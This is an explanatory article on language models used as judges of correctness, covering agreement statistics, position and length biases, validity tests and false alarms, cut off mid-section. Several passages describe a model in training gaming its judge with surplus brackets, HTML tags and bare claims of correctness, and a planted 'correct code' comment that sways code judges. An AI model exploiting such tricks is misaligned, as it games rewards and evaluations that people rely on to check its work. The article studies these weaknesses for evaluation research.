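# AI models as judges of correctness, and how far people can understand their verdicts

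## What it means for a model to judge correctness

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of using a large language model to assess whether a piece of work is correct or good. The work may be an exam answer, a proof, a program or a short story, and often another language model wrote it. Developers took up the practice because human assessment is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, fail on questions that have many good answers. The assessing model is called the judge, and its output is called the verdict. A verdict may be a score, a label such as "correct" or a choice between two answers. Many judges also write down their reasons, which are called the rationale.

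The term "LLM-as-a-judge" and the first systematic study of the method come from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compare answers that six chatbots gave to 80 two-part questions, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, do the same. GPT-4 agreed with the people a little over 80% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with one another. The models in that study are now outdated, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), written for people who build AI systems, sets out the same basic kinds of prompt for judging.

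### How a verdict comes about

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce a reply, the software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Verdicts are produced the same way, so a second run on the same prompt can give a different verdict.

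Some evaluators use the probabilities directly. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, prompted two open models to rate news summaries from 1 to 5. They took the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" at the position of the score, used them to compute a weighted average of the five scores, and rounded it. Suppose a judge gives "2" a probability of 0.05, "3" 0.15, "4" 0.50 and "5" 0.30. The average is 4.05, so the score is 4. Sampling a single token would instead produce a 5 in three runs out of ten.

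A model turns the prompt into probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. Gemma 3, one of the two models, has 62. Each layer passes on a list of several thousand numbers, and these lists are the model's internal states. People can't read much from them directly, but they can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the states as input and predicts some property of the text. Haldar and colleagues recorded the states just before the score, fitted probes to experts' ratings of 1,280 summaries and tested them on 320 more. For fluency, Gemma's own scores agreed with the experts' less than chance would (−0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while a probe on its states reached 0.58. The states therefore held information about fluency that the scores did not convey. The probe had experts' ratings to learn from and the judge had only a written rubric, so this result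 doesn't show that the judge "knew" the right rating and misreported it.

### Forms of verdict

Zheng and colleagues print a case that contains most of what a reader needs. Shortened and reworded, the prompt was this:

> Decide which answer to the question is better. Explain briefly, then write A, B, or C for a tie.
>
> Question: Benjamin buys 5 novels at $20 each, 3 history books at $30 each and 2 philosophy books at $45 each. How much does he spend?
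>
> Answer A: $115. Answer B: $295.

GPT-4 listed the three subtotals, $100, $90 and $90, but gave their sum as $295 and judged answer B correct. The sum is $280, so both answers are wrong. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the question alone, it found $280. It could do the arithmetic, and the wrong total in the prompt evidently misled it.

This is a pairwise comparison, so its verdict is relative. B can win even if both answers are wrong, and $295 is at least closer to the truth than $115. In its rationale, the judge also called B correct, which is a claim about one answer on its own. To get a verdict of that kind, the evaluator uses single-answer scoring, also called pointwise scoring, in which the judge sees one answer and gives it a label or a score from, say, 1 to 10.

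Comparison can reveal small differences that separate scores miss, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Comparing 10 systems takes 45 pairs, and comparing 100 takes 4,950. Scoring each system separately avoids this growth, though Zheng and colleagues warn that scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge changes. The choice often depends on the purpose. Learning that her proof is better than a classmate's doesn't tell a student whether it is correct, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists feedback to students, along with rubric-based grading, among the uses that need absolute scores.

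Either format can include a reference answer, which is known to be right. If the prompt includes the line "The right answer is $280", the judge only has to compare numbers. Zheng and colleagues tested something similar on ten maths questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 6 when the researchers told GPT-4 to solve the problem first, and to 3 when they gave it its own solution from a separate run as the reference.

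Twenty trials are few, but a much larger test with newer models had a similar result. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. They measured the gap between the models' average mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. The human mark was the one given by at least two of three human markers, except on the 32 questions where all three differed. The gap was 0.127 with no solution in the prompt, 0.083 with the official solution, and 0.316 with a deliberately falsified one (for example, with a flipped sign or a number ten times too large). The prompt told the models to mark against the solution and to be strict, which explains part of the increase with falsified solutions. Even so, the accuracy of a judge given a reference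 depends on whether the reference is correct.

### Three standards of correctness

A machine can settle some questions of correctness. For example, an engineer who doubts a circuit design can simulate it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes RTLReview-Bench, a study by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed pairs of hardware modules. Simulation had confirmed that one module in each pair was sound and the other had a bug. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the sound modules, and all but one model missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

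Under this standard, "the judge is 85% accurate" means that 15 of every 100 verdicts are factually wrong. A perfect score is possible, and a wrong verdict can't be excused as a difference of opinion. But the figure doesn't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. On a test with equal numbers of correct and buggy modules, a judge that rejects every buggy module and 30% of the correct ones is 85% accurate, and so is one that accepts every correct module and 30% of the buggy ones. Judges that read code without running it make both kinds of error. In *DevBench* (2026), the judge erred most often by being too lenient, typically with plausible code that contained a small logical mistake. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that five models rejected many correct programs, and rejected more of them when given elaborate prompts.

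When an answer can't be checked mechanically, the closest thing to an answer key is the judgment of competent people. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each labeled with the one that experienced researchers preferred. The best model matched the labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and they estimate that another researcher would match them 77% of the time. A model that scored 85% would therefore agree with the labels more often than another researcher is estimated to, and some of its remaining disagreements might be the experts' mistakes.

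The figure for human agreement also depends partly on how the test was made. Agreement among the researchers was 53% before they discussed their differences, 68% for the opinions they held strongly after discussion, and 77% only after Baig and colleagues dropped pairs with close scores. The same judge might well have had a different accuracy on the dropped pairs. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers ordinary professional work, the automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Sometimes there is hardly any expert standard to compare a judge with. When five experienced markers graded the same physics essays for Yeadon and colleagues, the average correlation between two markers' rankings was 0.054, where 0 means no relation, so comparing a judge's ranking with any one marker's would measure almost nothing.

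Taste is different, because a person who prefers the other story has made no mistake. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by AI models, from raters who did not know who wrote each one. Human readers rated the two groups similarly for creativity, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The model judge gave every AI story a 5 and rated the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities in the survey. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 models tried to pick the piece of writing that people preferred and succeeded 53.9% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. A score of 85% would still be a prediction rate, the share of cases in which a model picked what those particular readers picked. A different panel of readers could change that rate even if the model stayed the same.

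The best-known 85% in the field is the rate at which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in the study by Zheng and colleagues, compared with 81% between two people. Both figures exclude ties. With ties included, they fall to 66% and 63%, while random choice would give 33%. (Measures such as kappa correct for agreement expected by chance.) A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by siding with the majority. If nine people in ten prefer answer A, a judge that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

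Published accuracy figures don't always refer to the same standard. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses "accuracy" for matches with correctness labels on some datasets and with preferences on others. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows how much the choice of standard can matter. The same five judges and the same three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. On the quality of the answer as a piece of work, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66% as high.

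### Judging one's own answers

A model can also judge its own answer, which is called self-judgement. It may review the answer in the same conversation, with its earlier reasoning still in view, or a fresh run of the model may receive the answer with no sign of where it came from. Patwardhan and colleagues used self-judgement to improve results by having GPT-5 attempt a task four times and a GPT-5 judge select one of the attempts. The 2023 study also involved self-judgement, since GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the six models it judged.

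The distinction matters because a second opinion is most useful when its errors have different causes from those of the first. If a model gets an answer wrong because of a misreading, the same misreading may lead it to judge that answer correct. However, a preference for machine-written text is not always self-preference. Tutone and colleagues use that term for their judge's preference for AI stories, but five different models wrote those stories, so much of the preference must be for a kind of prose.

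### Where verdicts are used, and what errors cost

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A model judge's errors can include noise, which varies at random from one verdict to the next, and bias, which follows some feature of the answer, such as its length or a confident tone. How much harm each does depends on how the verdicts are used.

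In benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, a judge may mark thousands of answers. Noise then largely averages out, and a bias that lifts every system equally doesn't change the ranking, but a bias towards one system's style can lead researchers and customers to choose the wrong system. Some benchmarks check for this risk in advance. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, people labelled 300 answers, and the judge matched 92.67% of the labels. Other rankings look more reliable than they are. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), Feuer, Tseng and colleagues had judges score answers in a popular benchmark, Arena-Hard Auto, on five criteria and overall. For one judge, the criteria accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in its overall verdicts, yet the benchmark's method of turning verdicts into ratings produced an almost perfectly stable ranking.

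Verdicts also serve as training rewards. A model produces answers, a judge scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), this has become a standard method for tasks whose answers no program can check. Bias in the judge does far more harm here, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a run on school maths in which a small judge had the true answer in its prompt. The judge's scores still climbed steeply while accuracy on the test problems peaked early, because the model in training had begun adding surplus brackets and HTML tags that misled the judge. Answers can also gain credit by simply claiming to be correct. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), 3,082 answers flagged for claiming to be correct or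 to meet the rubric had an average score of 0.83. A judge told to give no credit for such claims alone gave them an average of 0.42. That second figure is also a model's verdict, but the gap is large.

The third use is monitoring a product in service, where a judge reads replies to real users and flags or blocks the bad ones. There is seldom an answer key for users' questions. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) addresses this problem for an AI dental hygiene coach. Good average accuracy is not enough in this setting, because each verdict concerns one reply to one person. A patient gets bad advice if the judge wrongly passes a reply. If it wrongly blocks one, the patient goes without good advice or a staff member has to step in.

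## Agreement, consistency and validity

Agreement is how often a judge's verdicts match labels from another source, usually people. Consistency is how often the judge gives the same verdict when it receives the same case again. Validity is the degree to which a verdict depends on the quality it should measure. For example, a verdict on whether a program works should change if someone breaks the program, but not if someone only renames its variables.

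None of these properties guarantees the next. If a judge has an 85% chance of agreeing with a correct answer key on each pair of answers, and its errors are independent between runs, two runs will give the same verdict on a pair only about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent, but its verdicts don't depend on which answer is better.

Agreement with people doesn't establish validity either. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that used only surface features of answers, such as length, punctuation and formatting. They tested the predictors on MT-Bench, the set of questions and human votes that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. The predictors picked the answer people preferred in 67.4% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. A judge could therefore score well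 above chance on this benchmark without understanding any of the answers.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who assign labels at random still agree sometimes, and they agree more often if both favour the same label. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own label frequencies but ignored the cases. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below it.

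Suppose people mark 100 of 200 programs correct and 100 incorrect. A judge also passes 100 and rejects 100, and it agrees with the people on 170 programs, so p_o is 0.85. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, the chance that both say "correct" would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance that both say "incorrect" would be the same, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

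Suppose that people mark 180 of the 200 programs correct, the judge also passes 180, and the two again agree on 170. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.17. The fall reflects a real weakness in the judge, because these counts imply that it caught only 5 of the 20 incorrect programs.

Some researchers distrust kappa in cases like this. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because one label dominates its validation sets by design, and kappa can then collapse even though the raters agree on almost everything. It reports alternatives such as PABAK, which for two labels sets chance agreement at one half. But PABAK would be 0.70 for both of the judges above and would hide the 15 missed programs. When labels are lopsided, the underlying counts are more informative than either statistic. (Sensitivity and specificity, the shares of correct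 answers passed and of incorrect answers rejected, summarise those counts directly.)

Kappa can be well below raw agreement even when labels are balanced. With two evenly used labels, kappa equals 2p_o − 1, where p_o is raw agreement, so the gap between them is the rate of disagreement, 1 − p_o. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the difference to a dominant category. Two evenly used labels would give a kappa of 0.60, so a dominant category isn't needed to explain a gap of that size.

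### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models from nine providers for *Reliability without Validity* (2026). The models judged pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with people's preferences, *JudgeBench* (2024) supplied 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked as better. The researchers turned off or restricted built-in reasoning in models that have it, so the results may not hold for judges that reason at length before they answer.

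The judges scored similarly on MT-Bench, with raw agreement from 0.788 to 0.851 and kappa from 0.376 to 0.511. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, with raw agreement of 0.849. On JudgeBench, kappa ranged more widely, from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, to 0.875 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Across three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, kappa was 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, and 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. The models had become much better at recognising correct answers, but their agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench had barely changed. People disagree with one another about MT-Bench answers, which limits how well any judge can match them.

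Rankings also changed with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A developer who chose it for its MT-Bench result and then used it to check mathematics would have picked one of the worst judges in the group.

Raw agreement can be misleading, as RewardBench shows. Its standard loading script puts the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picks the first answer would score 100%. But when every reference label is "first", kappa is zero for any judge that makes even one error, because the judge's agreement with the labels and the agreement expected by chance both equal the share of cases in which it picks the first answer. When Norman and colleagues randomized the answer order, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

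### Why the gap on MT-Bench is so large

Norman and colleagues call the difference between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation". On MT-Bench it was between 34 and 41 percentage points for every judge, and they conclude that a judge with 85% agreement there has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute this to MT-Bench's three labels (A, B and tie), which they describe as balanced, and argue that balanced labels raise chance agreement.

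The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. If three labels were used equally often, chance agreement would be one third, and Gemini's raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77. With two equally used labels, kappa would be 0.70. For kappa to be 0.511, chance agreement would have to be 0.69, which would require the judge and the people each to use one particular label, the same for both, about 81% of the time.

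The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover different sets of comparisons. Norman and colleagues state that their raw agreement leaves out the pairs that people called ties, but their kappa appears to include them. Suppose people call a tie on a fifth of the pairs and split the rest evenly between A and B. A judge that never calls a tie, and matches people on 85% of the pairs they did decide, agrees with them on 68% of all pairs. Chance agreement is 40%, so kappa is 0.47, well inside the reported range. The original MT-Bench results also fit this explanation. GPT-4's agreement was 66% when ties were included, which gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is one third.

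The other two benchmarks allow a further check because their labels contain no ties. If the labels are roughly balanced, the gap on these benchmarks should be close to the rate of disagreement. The table compares this prediction with the reported gap, averaged over the 21 judges.

| Benchmark | Average raw agreement | Gap predicted for two balanced labels | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.831 | 0.169 | 0.386 |
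| JudgeBench | 0.791 | 0.209 | 0.237 |
| RewardBench | 0.912 | 0.088 | 0.102 |

The prediction is close for JudgeBench and RewardBench but far off for MT-Bench. More than half of the MT-Bench gap therefore seems to come from how ties are treated. On pairs where people chose a winner, the best judges' kappa is probably near 0.70.

Ties still matter, because a judge that names a winner where people see no difference has disagreed with them, and a figure that leaves out such cases overstates their agreement. But some of these disagreements come from the prompt. *JudgeBench* tests one judge that has no way to declare a tie and another that chooses from five options, including "A=B".

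### Consistency and position bias

To measure test-retest consistency, researchers run a judge several times on the same prompts and count how often the verdicts match. The result depends heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs rarely differ. Earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite found that verdicts matched more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Norman and colleagues used temperature 0, and consistency on MT-Bench averaged 0.944 on a statistic closely related to kappa. Much of that consistency comes from the temperature setting, so the score is weak evidence about the judges themselves.

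Some judges also fail to give a usable verdict. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that a small general-purpose model judging code gave a verdict in the required form for only about 44% of inputs. A consistency figure based only on usable verdicts would not reflect these failures.

An evaluator has to show each pair of answers in both orders to detect position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of its position. Repeating the same prompt can't reveal it. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins departed from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. A value of 0.192 means that one position won about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both. Qwen was also the most consistent judge in the study, at 0.992, but had one of the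 lowest kappas on JudgeBench, at 0.289.

A low score on this measure can be misleading as well. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020, yet swapping the answers changed 18% of its verdicts. The score was low because the changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Some of them were probably ordinary variation between runs, since this judge was also among the least consistent. Whatever their cause, they affect a user who relies on a single verdict.

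### Testing validity one change at a time

The most direct test of validity is to change one feature of an answer and see whether the verdict changes, which it shouldn't if the feature is irrelevant to correctness.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran this test on programs. For each of five languages, they took one correct and one incorrect human solution to each of 200 problems from a beginners' programming contest, and removed all comments from the programs. Models then judged whether each program was correct, before and after edits that didn't change its behaviour. Some edits added the comment "correct code", a description of the author as an expert or a beginner, or a wrong description of the task. Others replaced variable names with 24 random letters or inserted functions that the program never used.

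All the judges were affected. When programs had the comment "correct code" at the top, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 82.8% of the correct Python programs, up from 64.2%, but rejected only 65.3% of the incorrect ones, down from 80.7%. Its average accuracy over the two groups rose slightly, from 72.5% to 74.1%, even though the comment made it much more lenient. Wrong descriptions had the opposite effect, reducing GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%.

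Random letters as variable names make a program harder for people to read, yet they made Gemini 2.0 Flash more favourable. It rejected 63.5% of incorrect Python programs with their original names and 51.8% with random ones. Eight unused functions lowered the rejection rate to about 47%. Moon and colleagues reduced the average shift on incorrect programs from 8.4 points to 4.1 by telling the judge to write test cases before giving a verdict. All of these judges are now old, and the effects may differ in size for current ones.

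A judge that never changes its verdict passes every test of this kind. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators must also make small relevant changes that should alter the verdict. They prove that a judge can do well on one kind of test and as badly as possible on the other. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 1 for stability and 0 for sensitivity to relevant changes, while one that changes its verdict after every edit scores 0 and 1. Both average 0.5, so a single combined score can't distinguish them.

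Their own experiment concerned scientific claims that go beyond the evidence. For example, in the sentence "the method may improve performance in this basin", changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the claim's scope, and removing "may" strengthens the claim. Three people checked the edits without knowing which sentence was the original. The final set had 246 relevant edits and 96 irrelevant ones, which changed only the formatting, tone or word order. Seven judges, most of them small models, then scored the sentences, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that turned scores into verdicts.

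The verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits, but changed after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. This contrast is partly a result of the method, because the researchers chose cut-offs that kept verdicts stable on at least 90% of irrelevant edits. The judges did respond to meaning, since relevant edits changed their verdicts about six times as often as irrelevant ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the relevant edits, compared with about two thirds for the judges overall. Judges detected a stronger quantifier, such as "all" in place of "some", 44.5% of the time, and a missing hedge, such as "may", only 21% of the time.

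Larger models do better on a related test. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of experiments from published machine learning papers and had a language model plant one methodological flaw in a copy of each. The median edit changed 2% of the text. They estimate that 86% of the 1,858 pairs contain a real and consequential flaw, based on a check by people with graduate training in the field. Claude Opus 5 saw each pair in both orders and picked the sound design both times for 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

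When judges erred, they often named the flaw and then dismissed it as standard practice, or chose the flawed design because it gave more detail. Detail and convention usually accompany good methods, so a judge that relies on them will agree with experts much of the time. In these pairs, though, the detail or the conventional choice was sometimes the flaw.

### Older biases in newer judges

CALM, a 2024 benchmark by Ye and colleagues, covers twelve biases of this kind. It tests whether a judge is swayed by an answer's position, length or emotional tone, or by appeals to authority, claims that most people preferred the answer, irrelevant details, references to social groups, visible model names, or labels that describe the answer as a refined version. It also tests whether reasoning steps affect the verdict, whether the judge favors its own answers, and whether it misses logical fallacies.

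Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, object to calling the last item a bias. They call it an error, because a judge that overlooks a fallacy has misjudged the quality of the answer. They reserve "bias" for cases in which something irrelevant changes the verdict while the quality stays the same. The remedies differ, since a more capable model should make fewer errors but may keep its biases.

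Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve biases under this definition. It starts from pairs of answers that people have compared. In most tests, a model rewrites the pair so that the worse answer gains a misleading feature, such as extra length or attractive formatting, and the better answer loses it. In the tests for gender and race, the better answer gains a statement about its author's identity. A second model discards pairs in which the rewriting seems to have made the worse answer the better one. The score is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after these changes. The table shows seven of the twelve biases for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest general-purpose judge in the test, and three models from 2025.

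| Feature (% of correct verdicts lost) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 66.0 | 11.2 | 30.5 | 13.0 |
| Position | 52.8 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 25.4 |
| Formatting | 41.1 | 22.1 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Majority opinion | 43.6 | 19.5 | 8.8 | 22.6 |
| Authority | 28.2 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Race | 21.7 | 12.7 | 25.5 | 16.9 |
| Gender | 16.3 | 10.3 | 18.9 | 13.4 |

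Appeals to authority have lost most of their effect. Length, position and formatting have lost much of theirs, but each still made at least one of the newer judges lose more than a fifth of its correct verdicts. The effects of race and gender have hardly changed, and they are larger for o4-mini than for GPT-3.5. Some of the smaller figures may be noise, since a judge that varies between runs would lose a few correct verdicts even on unchanged answers.

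Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favor longer answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues lengthened 23 answers that contained lists by adding a reworded copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and concluded that evaluators no longer need to prioritize this bias in standard comparisons.

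That conclusion seems premature. Norman and colleagues correlated length with verdicts across ordinary answers, without changing the length of any answer. The near-zero correlations are also surprising, because if length helps to predict people's votes on MT-Bench, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest, a judge that matches about 85% of those votes should show some correlation with length too. JudgeBiasBench tested directly for an effect of length and found one in every judge, although it used different and mostly older judges.

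Position bias has also shrunk on easy material. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude v1 in 24%. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions and questions about documents. It found that larger models were less affected and that models with extended reasoning were almost immune. The improvement was uneven across languages. Moving the correct option changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by up to 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

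The bias returns on harder judging tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a position bias of 0.004 on MT-Bench, one of the lowest that Norman and colleagues measured. In the test by Ebadian and colleagues, it picked the sound experiment about 66% of the time when each pair was shown in one order, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. For about 46% of pairs, it chose the same position both times, whichever design was there. The benchmark's makers had removed pairs that some models solved in both orders, which makes this figure higher than it would be on unselected pairs. Still, the bias differed so much between the two tasks that a developer can't assume a measurement from one task holds for another.

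The direction of the bias varies too. Most of the judges in the 2023 study favoured the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of news summaries in which swapping the order revealed a bias in Claude Haiku 4.5. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in one.

Evaluators can reduce the effect of answer order by judging each pair in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did. This doubles the number of judgments, and a tie recorded this way doesn't show which answer is better. Scoring each answer separately removes the effect of order, but the judges that Ebadian and colleagues tested were 4 to 19 points less accurate when they scored answers this way.

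Another approach is to train the bias away. Zhou and colleagues trained a small judge on pairs in which the worse answer had a misleading feature, and the share of correct verdicts it lost fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. However, the trained judge was more accurate on the altered pairs (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%). Adding the misleading features should not have helped a judge that ignored them, so it had probably learned to treat them as signs of a worse answer. Something similar happened with RewardBench, whose designers tried to prevent long answers from having an advantage. According to Chen and colleagues, the shorter answer is now the right choice in 59.7% of its pairs, so a judge can still score above chance by always choosing the shorter answer.

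## What a single verdict is worth

Measures such as kappa describe a judge over many cases. Someone who receives one verdict wants to know how likely that verdict is to be right. That depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity (the shares of correct answers it passes and of incorrect answers it rejects) and on the base rate, which is the share of answers that were correct in the first place. (Researchers who treat the error as the thing to detect use "sensitivity" and "specificity" the other way round.)

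Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the three:

P(correct, given a pass) = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

The numerator is the share of all answers that are correct and pass. The denominator adds the share that are incorrect but pass.

### Judges that approve almost everything

A pass from an AI judge can mean little, as a study from the National University of Singapore shows. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether each piece of feedback, including its own, was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and the researchers checked the judges' verdicts against those labels. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid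 feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 marks 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct. It passes 672 of the correct answers and 225 of the 300 incorrect ones. Since 672 of the 897 answers it passes are correct, a verdict of "correct" raises the probability that an answer is correct only from 70% to 74.9%.

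A rejection from the same judge is much more informative. It rejects 75 incorrect answers and 28 correct ones, so a rejected answer has a 73% chance of being wrong, up from 30%. This is because the judge passes correct answers only 1.3 times as often as incorrect ones, but rejects incorrect answers about six times as often as correct ones.

In the study itself, only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. At that base rate, the judge in the example would be right about 91% of the time, and a judge that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Overall accuracy can therefore be high even when a judge catches few errors or none.

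Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with a sensitivity of 83.8% and a specificity of 53.5%. A pass from Gemini is stronger evidence of correctness than a pass from the other judges, although Jain and colleagues cite it as evidence that even a leading model struggles as a judge. With 70% of answers correct, a pass from Gemini would raise the probability of correctness to 81%. However, Gemini rejects 16% of correct answers instead of 4%.

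More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so no way of counting their votes could have caught it. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier. The twelve newer models in RTLReview-Bench mostly made the opposite error and rejected sound hardware designs. Sensitivity and specificity depend on both the judge and the task, so an evaluator has to measure them on the task in question.

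### When real faults are rare

A judge that catches nearly every fault can still give warnings that are mostly wrong. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) estimates that 25% of its strongest judge's warnings would be right if 1% of cases contained a fault, and 63% if 5% did. Both figures fit a judge that warns about 33 times as often on a faulty case as on a sound one. The judge is equally good at both fault rates, but at 1% there are 99 sound cases for every faulty one, so even its low rate of false alarms produces more false warnings than correct ones.

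MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, ran into this problem. It uses AI judges to check its products' replies for particular failures, such as factual errors or excessive praise. The judges check replies after they are sent, and staff review the flagged ones to decide whether to change the product. When a second model re-examined 140,000 flags from a six-month period, it did not confirm 94% of them.

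In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) describe how the company responded. They ran 21 of its evaluators, each a judge with a rubric for one kind of failure, on 2,482 synthetic test cases. The evaluators raised 4,002 flags, but only 24 of them (0.6%) pointed to real failures. False alarms made up less than 8% of the roughly 52,000 verdicts, but real failures were so rare that the false alarms still far outnumbered the correct flags.

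The team made three changes. First, it chose the best judge model for each evaluator. Second, for most evaluators, it required several runs of the same judge, up to five, to agree before raising a flag. If a judge wrongly flags 8% of sound replies and its errors are independent, it will flag the same sound reply three times in a row 0.05% of the time. But a badly worded rubric can cause the same error in every run, and repetition can't remove those errors. Third, the team rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear and serious failures counted. For example, the old rubric for excessive praise treated three phrases of praise close together as a failure, even if the reply also gave the student specific corrections.

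After the changes, the evaluators raised 88 flags on the same cases, and 43 of them (49%) were correct. They also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written as a check.

The improvement is large, but the reported figures probably overstate it. The team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases it used to report the result. It also checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. The 570 severe failures were blatant by design, so catching them doesn't show how many moderate failures the new system misses. Rohlfs and colleagues accept the risk of missing moderate failures in a queue that guides product decisions, but say the same rule would be wrong for a system that has to protect users in real time.

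### Correcting a judged pass rate

Benchmarks and quality reports usually give the share of answers that a judge passed. If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can use that figure to estimate the share that were actually correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) does this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

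The answers that pass are the correct ones the judge recognised and the incorrect ones it missed:

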